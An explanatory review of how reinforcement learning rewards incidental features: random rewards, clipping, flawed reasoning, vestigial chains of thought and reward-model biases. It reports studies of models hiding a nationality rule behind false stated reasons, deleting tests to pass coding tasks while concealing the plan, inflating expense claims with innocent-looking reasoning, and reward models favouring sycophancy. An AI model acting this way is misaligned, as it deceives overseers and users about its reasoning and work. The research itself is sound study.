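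Engineers can limit drift by halving the size of each update and using twice as many groups. A useful feature then gains as much as before, while the typical drift shrinks by a factor of √2. GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference policy also limits drift, because it adds a pull back towards the starting frequency. Some experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues described below, set that penalty to zero.

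### Rewards from a coin flip

Training on random rewards can raise a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba built for mathematics, and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. The gain is surprising because, under random rewards, every feature of the output gets credit only by coincidence, as the tic did. Training would therefore be expected to change the policy's habits at random and, on average, teach it nothing.

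The researchers also tried rewards that were wrong instead of random. Rewarding only answers that matched a selected incorrect label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any response with a boxed expression raised it by 13.8 points. These gains are less strange than those from random rewards, which favour no kind of response, because the wrong rewards still favour finished solutions in the expected form. When the researchers changed the probability of a random reward to 0.3, 0.7 or 0.001, they got similar gains at different speeds. At a probability of zero, nothing changed, as follows from the formula.

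The gains did not carry over well to other models or to new problems. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward carried no information. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call *code reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its working, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Accuracy also rose when the researchers encouraged code through the prompt or by rewarding it, so writing code probably does help this model.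 Nathan Lambert, a co-author, concludes in his Interconnects commentary, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that training on these models largely consists of getting them to use code more.

More frequent use of code accounts for only part of the gain, though. At 65% code, the accuracies with and without code average out to 49.4%, the model's starting accuracy. If both had stayed the same, a rise to 90% code would have lifted the total to 57.6%, and code in every answer would have lifted it to 60.9%. The model reached about 71%, so accuracy must also have improved among answers with code, answers without it, or both.

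Code reasoning is not strictly an incidental feature here, because it affects whether the answer is right. But the reward provided no evidence that it was useful. It matters what process strengthened it, because the same process could just as easily strengthen a bad habit.

### How clipping can favour existing habits

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a safety limit that GRPO takes from PPO. Training often makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. With a common setting, a token in a rollout with a positive advantage gets no further push upward once its ratio passes 1.2, and one in a rollout with a negative advantage gets no further push downward once its ratio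 falls below 0.8.

| Ratio of current to original probability | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push under coin-flip rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

The last column agrees with a derivation in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). When noise flips half the rewards, the expected update is zero inside the limits, and outside them it points back towards the limits. So far, the rule treats increases and decreases the same way.

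The asymmetry arises because no probability can exceed 1. A token that started at a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to pass the upper limit, but it passes the lower limit at 0.72, so clipping can only correct it upward. A token that started at 0.02 passes the upper limit at 0.024 and the lower one at 0.016, so clipping can correct it in either direction. Over many random rewards, tokens that the policy already strongly favoured should gain a little probability, on net, from the alternatives.

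If clipping amplifies whatever a model usually does, that would explain how training on uninformative rewards can strengthen a habit and why the result depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math's usual behavior includes a helpful way of working, while a Llama model's may not.

### What happens without clipping

If clipping caused the gains, they should disappear when it is switched off. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and training settings that followed those of Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping also affected only about one token in a thousand.

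They support this with a calculation that the ordinary part of the update is, on average, at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero while the bias from clipping keeps pushing in the same direction. As with the tic and the useful feature, a small consistent push can outweigh a large random one if training goes on long enough. The experiment's gains without clipping make it unlikely that clipping is necessary for the effect.

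Clipping did clearly affect *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over different outputs. Entropy fell throughout training with clipping, making the model more predictable, and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. When the researchers trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Making the policy more confident helps only if it already puts most of its probability on good answers.

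Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on how much credit random rewards take away from correct rollouts. With *n* correct rollouts in a group of *G*, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \;=\; \frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, this value is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which fits the reported observation that strong models had smoother training curves. But the same expression also gives the total credit that correct rollouts would have received from accurate rewards. Random rewards therefore remove all of that credit on average, for both strong and weak models. The argument explains why training is less disturbed in strong models, but not why they improve.

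They also used a different prompt, which told the model to box its answer, and the same model then started at about 64% on the same benchmark instead of 49.4%. Random rewards raised its score to about 70%, averaged over six runs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that this model is very sensitive to prompts. A better prompt might have produced much of the original 21-point gain without any training.

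### Memorized answers or a usable skill

Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B could do so in 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

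Contamination explains the difference between Qwen and Llama well, along with the poor results on AIME 2025. Whether the effect depends on contamination is less clear. Chen and colleagues got gains from a stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, and took this as evidence against contamination, but they also report signs of contamination in that model's base and in its teacher. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, possibly contaminated too, gained almost nothing, which suggests that memorized problems are not enough to produce the gains.

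Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by testing on newly generated arithmetic questions, whose answers no model could have memorized. They used saved copies of one OLMo model from different points in its original training. Copies from the end of general pre-training gained little from random rewards, but copies from the next stage, which used more selective, task-focused data, could gain a great deal. Shao and colleagues had found no such benefit in their OLMo models on MATH-500. This suggests that the gains depend more on how well a model's existing abilities match the task, sometimes called model-task alignment, than on the model's family.

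Mao and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the model or the rollouts by training an earlier and a later copy of the model on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With rollouts from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this gap, because both copies received the same accidental rewards for the same answers.

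In another experiment the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. Apparently, even with no problem to solve, the instruction was enough to bring out a way of working that training could strengthen.

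This account fits the widest range of observations, but it does not explain how random pushes become an improvement. Individual runs also varied enormously. When the later copy trained on rollouts from the earlier one, its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The other fifteen runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. Drift would produce this spread if a few runs landed by chance on a skill the model already had. The best run's result also partly reflects selection, since the researchers could identify that run only by checking its answers.

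## Credit for whatever accompanies a correct answer

An accurate checker's reward always matches whether the final answer is correct, unlike a reward assigned by coin flip. But the checker evaluates only that answer, so bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer is reinforced too.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how few weighings on a balance will find one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so its later deductions have no basis. It still correctly answers two and gets the full reward.

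A rollout like this is called a *flawed positive*, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define in *FAPO* as one whose final answer matches the known solution although at least one reasoning step is logically invalid. They examined correct solutions from three Qwen and Llama models and found that 20% to 40% were flawed. Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 26% of the correct ones were flawed.

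Both groups used language models as judges, and these make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that many of the models they tried were too harsh, objecting to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. Their definition, read literally, also counts a solution as flawed even if the model notices and corrects the bad step. So the share of correct answers that depend on bad reasoning could be smaller than these figures.

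Ding and colleagues also tracked flawed positives during a training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share stayed at about 30%. Their earlier analysis had suggested that flawed positives would fade as a model improved. It sorted problems by how often a model solved them, treated the often-solved problems as a stand-in for late training, and found that flawed positives were much rarer on those problems. But this compared different problems under one fixed policy, and a problem that a model usually solves may have fewer steps to get wrong.

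In another run, the researchers gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended well ahead of an ordinary run on the AIME 2024 competition problems. They conclude that flawed positives help early, when the model can produce few fully correct solutions and a faulty route to the right answer is better than none, but later take credit away from sound solutions. The training method the paper is named after gives flawed positives a reward halfway between those for right and wrong answers, which favours them only while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions.

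### Why sound reasoning usually gains

Training on correct answers can reward flawed positives without favouring bad reasoning overall. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it favours good reasoning, even though the checker evaluates only the final answer. Their main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning.

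Let *p* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the success rate of sound rollouts and β that of unsound ones. The average reward is then

$$\mu \;=\; p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

and in a large group the expected GRPO advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{sound}] \;=\; \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{unsound}] \;=\; \frac{-\,p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

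where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one.

Suppose half the rollouts are sound, sound ones succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, which gives four kinds of rollout:

| Reasoning | Answer | Share of rollouts | Advantage |
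|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 45% | +0.82 |
| Sound | Wrong | 5% | −1.22 |
| Unsound | Right (flawed positive) | 15% | +0.82 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 35% | −1.22 |

The average advantage is +0.61 for sound rollouts and −0.61 for unsound ones. But a flawed positive gets +0.82, the same as a sound solution with a correct answer, because both received a reward of 1. Unsound reasoning becomes less likely only because seven in ten unsound rollouts fail. In this example, a quarter of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, which is within the range Ding and colleagues measured, so their figures are compatible with the theorem.

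The theorem is the covariance rule with soundness as the feature, and the same algebra works for any other feature that accompanies success. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why reasoning grows longer during training. If long solutions succeed 60% of the time, short ones 50%, and both are equally common, long solutions have an expected advantage of +0.10 and short ones −0.10. The update makes long solutions more likely whether the extra steps helped or merely came with a more careful approach. The researchers suggest this could be the root of "over-thinking", which means reasoning at length about easy problems.

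Wen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained on verifiable rewards. Earlier work had found that a base model often catches up with its trained version if both get many attempts at each problem and one right answer is enough. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model has many chances to guess correctly in a thousand attempts. When they counted an attempt only if a judge model also accepted its reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 even with 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and absent on a third that contains many physics problems.

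Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and checked the reasoning along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. This conflicts with the flat 30% that Ding and colleagues saw, but the two groups used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical. Both groups found that correct answers with flawed reasoning persist through training. After 180 steps, Wen and colleagues' model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

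### Shortcuts with above-average success

The theorem compares the average sound rollout with the average unsound one, and unsound reasoning is a mixed group. In the example above, suppose a third of the unsound rollouts use a shortcut, such as trying small numbers until one fits, that succeeds 80% of the time. The other two thirds succeed 5% of the time. Unsound reasoning as a whole still succeeds 30% of the time and still has an expected advantage of −0.61. The shortcut's own expected advantage, however, is

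$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{0.49}\;\approx\;+0.41$$

Training therefore spreads the shortcut while it discourages unsound reasoning in general.

A method of reasoning becomes more common when it succeeds more often than the policy's current average, which rises during training. Once the average success rate passes 80%, the shortcut starts to become less common. This would account for the finding that flawed positives help early and hinder later, at least for shortcuts that sound reasoning eventually outperforms. It may also explain a steady share of flawed reasoning among correct answers. The update favors whichever unsound methods work best, which raises the success rate of unsound reasoning, whereas Wen and colleagues expect that rate to fall during training. If sound reasoning grew from 50% to 60% of rollouts in the example while the success rate of unsound reasoning rose from 30% to 45%, a quarter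 of the correct answers would still be flawed.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A model may have biases from its original training that happen to produce right answers, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen those biases.

### Reasoning left over from training

If sound and unsound reasoning succeed equally often, α − β is zero, and so are both expected advantages. This happens most obviously when the model no longer needs the written reasoning to find the answer. The reward then puts no consistent pressure on the chain of thought, which can drift.

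Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares such text to a vestigial organ, which persists after it has lost its function. He had expected training to trim reasoning down to the tokens that help, but came to think that it often leaves useless ones. Early in training, a model writes some reasoning and happens to give a rewarded answer, and the update makes both more likely. Meanwhile, the model may learn to get the answer in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. From then on, explicit reasoning succeeds no more often than irrelevant reasoning, so training no longer reinforces it over irrelevant reasoning. Irrelevant reasoning isn't penalised either, so training doesn't remove it. The text that remains depends on which kinds of text accompanied reward while the model was still learning.

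Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, by Arditi and colleagues (2025), who describe their results as preliminary. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct invented loan applications with details such as age, occupation, income, expenses and nationality. In the system prompt, they asked the model to reason about whether the applicant would repay and then approve or reject the loan. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. They trained the model with GRPO, and most of the reward depended on following the rule, with smaller amounts for the right format. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

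The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in an opening summary of the application. But the stated reasons changed with nationality. The model called the deficit a minor concern for a Canadian who spent $1,090 more than he earned, but called the risk of default relatively high for an American with identical finances.

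Other versions of the experiment used different hidden rules, based on attributes such as gender, education or net income. Before training, the researchers measured whether solutions that openly used the relevant attribute were correct more or less often than the rest. Training tended to make open use more common when it was associated with correct answers and rarer when it was associated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, but their direction is what one would expect if training credits whatever accompanies a correct answer.

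One rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned. A model that mentions net income will normally treat a surplus as a reason to approve, which is wrong under this rule. It is more likely to answer correctly if it ignores or downplays net income. Biddulph argues that training therefore reinforced evasive reasoning that was no use to the model and contained no hidden message.

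### Does the loan model use its reasoning?

To test whether the reasoning was vestigial, Arditi forced the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. In an earlier test, he kept the reasoning fixed and changed the nationality in the application, using 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. Discussion below the original post led to two follow-up tests.

| Change to the trained loan model's input | Result |
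|---|---|
| No reasoning, original prompt | Follows the rule in 73.6% of cases |
| No reasoning, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | Follows the rule in 81.3% of cases |
| Nationality switched, reasoning kept | 85% of recommendations unchanged |
| Nationality switched, reasoning kept, model may add to it | 75% unchanged |
| Nationality switched, first half of reasoning kept, model continues | About 37% unchanged |

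Biddulph reads the first two results as confirmation that the reasoning is vestigial, and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous, because the model loses much of its advantage over guessing. Half the applicants are Canadian, so guessing would follow the rule 50% of the time. The model normally beats guessing by 49.5 percentage points, but without reasoning it does so by only 23.6 or 31.3, a loss of about 52% or 37% of its margin.

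The third result points the other way, because when the reasoning and the nationality disagree, the recommendation usually follows the reasoning. One commenter replied that the model may still decide from the nationality at the outset, write a justification, and then read its decision off the justification because that is easier than finding one word in the application. On this view, the justification is a "reliable cache", a stored copy of a decision already made, and longer or more varied training would make the model depend on it less. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay on time, so 85% is, if anything, surprisingly low.

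The tests are compatible if the decision affects the recommendation by two routes, one directly from the application and one through the text. In normal use the routes agree, and each works fairly well alone. The last test fits this too, since the model usually gave the recommendation that suited the new nationality when half the text was removed. "Vestigial" is therefore too strong for this model, because the text does have an effect. But the text's specific claims about deficits and job security are incidental, since any wording with the same favourable or unfavourable slant would presumably have the same effect.

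*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a model's written reasoning can become unreliable for monitoring. In *post-hoc rationalization*, the model settles on an answer first and then writes an explanation for it. In *encoded reasoning*, ordinary-looking text conceals information. In *internalized reasoning*, the model stops writing out its real reasoning. The loan model shows signs of all three, so a single label would leave out part of its behavior.

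### How far the argument extends

Readers of Biddulph's post doubted that the loan case is good evidence about stronger models. One expected useless reasoning to disappear if training penalized length, rewarded only outcomes and used inputs like those in the test. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but advised against it because it might teach models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

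A stronger objection is that a model can apply a one-word rule in a single forward pass but can't produce a twenty-line proof that way. Biddulph replied that it might learn to do steps 1 to 5 in one pass, 6 to 10 in the next, and so on, while still writing out all twenty, but he offered no experiment on this. Another commenter had trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding it for larger claims and penalizing it for openly planning to lie. The model inflated its claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and kept doing so when the commenter deleted the reasoning. But the commenter had failed to create a case in which the bad behaviour both needed planning and escaped the penalty. That suggests the written text is harder to separate from the behaviour when the task requires the text.

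Biddulph also applies his account to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on outcomes, the model wrote a brief plan to delete the tests and did so. When training also penalized any mention of such plans, it wrote a long, apparently honest attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph suggests that the long attempt was left over from when the model did try to solve the problem. A commenter asked why the attempt survived in only one run, since deleting the tests immediately would earn the same reward in both. Biddulph answered that a model may prefer to start with some kind of plan, and the penalty had ruled out the brief plan to delete the tests. He said the difference might also be due to chance.

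### Measuring whether reasoning matters

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), by Yu and colleagues, tests the question on many more tasks. The paper uses two measures. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain after each token *k*, force an answer, and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full chain of *T* tokens. They then compute

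$$\text{CIR} \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

where the two *p*s are the answer's probability after the shortened chain and after the full one. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero when they are the same. If the model is already as sure of its answer before it starts reasoning as it is at the end, CIR is close to zero.

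*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) shows whether the chain makes sense by itself. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain can pass this test with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

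The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections and then use them. In a matrix task, accuracy improved, but the reasoning shrank to vague plans that a reader could not check.

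CIR can be low even when part of the reasoning is indispensable. Suppose a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its chain of thought, raising the answer's probability from 0 to 1, and then keeps writing. Nine tenths of the terms in the average are zero, so CIR is at most 0.1. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained separate models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, models trained to reason finished about 5 points behind those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points ahead. In the first group of tasks, then, the reward had been strengthening reasoning that the model did not need.

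Tasks with higher CIR before training also tended to have higher CIR afterwards (correlation 0.40), and the same was true of SR (0.62). This fits the vestigial account, in which training preserves the kinds of text the model already produces unless the reward distinguishes useful text from useless text.

The paper describes two remedies. One is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out.

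| Examples imitated first | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. In terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, the examples gave the model a kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more often than answering without it, so the reward could reinforce it.

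The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could in principle inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question. The added rewards barely improved accuracy on tasks where it started near zero, since they contain no information about how to solve those tasks. A high CIR shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning text, which can still be dishonest. The loan model's recommendation depended on text that gave false reasons.

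### Reasoning that readers can't follow

Text that looks useless may still be useful to the model. Fourteen models, ten of them trained to reason at length, answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 sometimes reasoned illegibly, with stray names, foreign words and broken phrases in the middle of a chemistry argument, and then gave their final answers in normal prose. The six Claude models' reasoning stayed legible. DeepSeek-V3, the base for both R1 models, almost never wrote illegibly, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause.

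QwQ gave 36% more wrong answers when it had to answer from only the part of its reasoning before the text became illegible. Illegible text was also more common on harder questions, even after allowing for their longer chains. These results are evidence against the idea that illegible passages are pure waste. The small puzzle models, by contrast, could often do without their reasoning altogether. GPQA questions usually take several steps, so a single forward pass is less likely to be enough.

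The test cut the chain at the first badly illegible passage, though, so it also removed any readable reasoning that came later, and a model stopped halfway through a hard problem would probably do worse anyway. Across 100 attempts at each question, QwQ was about as likely to be right when its reasoning was legible as when it wasn't, with an average correlation of only 0.06. The illegible text is therefore unlikely to be an efficient private code. It may still help in some other way, for instance by giving the model more forward passes in which to compute, or it may not help at all. Deleting only the illegible passages would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

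## Spurious correlations in reward models

Unlike an accurate answer checker, a reward model can directly reward an incidental feature, such as the padding in the earlier example. The error then comes from what the reward model learned from people's comparisons, before reinforcement learning began.

### One comparison, many differences

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If *r* is the score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is

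$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and guesses 1869, which is right. Answer A confirms the date, begins "Yes, you are right" and adds two sentences of background. Answer B gives a wrong date and no background. Both end with an offer of further help. A rater picks A. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, training changes the weight *w* of feature *k* by

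$$\Delta w_k \;\propto\; \big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\big(\phi_k(\text{chosen})-\phi_k(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where Δr is the current gap between the two scores. If every feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the correct date, the agreement and the background all gain the same weight. The offer of help gains nothing, because both answers contain it. The rater may have looked only at the date, but the label would have been the same if the agreement had decided the matter. This is the credit assignment problem again, with a group of two answers instead of eight rollouts.

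More comparisons can separate correctness from agreement with the user and from length if they include answers that agree with the user but are wrong, or that are correct but brief. Without such cases, many reward functions fit the data equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity does not depend on the number of comparisons.

### Accurate reward models that trained bad robots

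In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) examined the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward and used it to label pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of a robot's states and movements. The reward model scored each moment of a trajectory and added up the scores, so training had to divide credit for each label among moments as well as features. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

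| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These results come from the largest training set, which had 52,326 comparisons. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the failing policies had learned what they were trained to do.

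In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had put a slight positive weight on joint speed, which did little harm within the range of speeds in the comparisons. Spinning took the speed far outside that range, so the small weight produced a large bonus. In the feeding task, the model had learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving when the spoon moves behind the patient's head.

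Tien and colleagues then removed joint speeds and angles from the reward model's input. Removing these *distractor features*, which the true reward ignores, greatly improved the policies. In the reaching task, performance worsened almost in proportion to the number left in. Label errors also harmed performance, and with noisy labels a larger dataset produced worse policies. The researchers attribute this to the extra pairs of similar trajectories that come from adding data without adding variety, since labellers are more likely to get those pairs wrong. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy trained a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

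They also hid the food particles from the reward model in the feeding task. The robot then brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward learned to feed the patient without seeing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward.

### Planting a phrase

Unlike in the robot studies, where the reward models picked up distractors that nobody had planted, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately added one to text data in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They took 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question and tentatively suggests the correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response with a probability of 80% and before the rejected one with a probability of 20%. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores to train a policy based on Llama-3 8B.

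To measure the effect, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. Two modified reward models, described below, lowered the figure to 62.64% and 19.78%. The paper's text describes the count slightly differently from its table, so the exact criterion is uncertain.

The experiment shows that the choice of reward model can largely determine whether a policy uses a planted phrase. It shows less about where the phrase came from, because the researchers had first trained the policy to imitate the preferred responses, so it already tended to say "Yes, you are right." before any reinforcement learning. The user's suggestion was also correct, so the result does not show that the policy would agree with a mistaken user.

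Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested reward models by adding an uninformative phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions were independent, only the preferred answer had the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 4%. The odds are 16 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry fit adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the reward of an answer with the phrase. To outweigh that bonus, the content alone would have to give the answer without the phrase at least a 94% chance of being preferred.

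Judgements of ordinary dialogue are rarely that clear. On unaltered data, the standard reward model agreed with people's choices only 70.6% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the altered pairs and tested it on pairs where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers, its accuracy fell to 59.2%.

### Biases in current reward models

Experiments with planted features show that reward models can learn an irrelevant cue. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* to find out which cues existing models had learned. Four were close to the best available on a standard benchmark, and the fifth, based on the older DeBERTa network, served as a comparison. The researchers mostly changed one feature at a time and recorded how the reward scores changed, which directly tests what the models reward.

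The sycophancy test used questions for which each reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion from the user, then added one. A perfect model would always score a correct suggestion highest and would never score a wrong one highest. The confidence test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and compared the label that scored highest with whether the model could identify the correct answer.

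| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Correlation of favoured confidence label with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |

DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted almost all correct suggestions, but it also accepted most wrong ones, even though it had picked the correct answer before seeing them. Even the best model switched to the user's wrong answer on nearly a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly.

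Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer tended to lower its score from all five reward models. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. A preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is right, but the models sometimes ranked a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to drop hedges whether or not its answers are correct.

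Moving the correct answer option also changed the models' accuracy, by between 2% and 28%. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last position.

To measure style bias, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and used this as an index of how much the text sounded like that model. They compared the index for ten language models with the rewards for 4,800 real completions. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks is associated with one language model's style. The researchers did not edit the texts, so some of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality between the language models.

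### How much of the length effect is spurious?

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers tended to get higher rewards. They treated this as a bias, but a long answer may score higher for three reasons: it contains more useful information, answers to its prompt score higher in general, or the model rewards length itself. Only the last is clearly spurious, and none of the studies described here reports what percentage of the correlation it explains.

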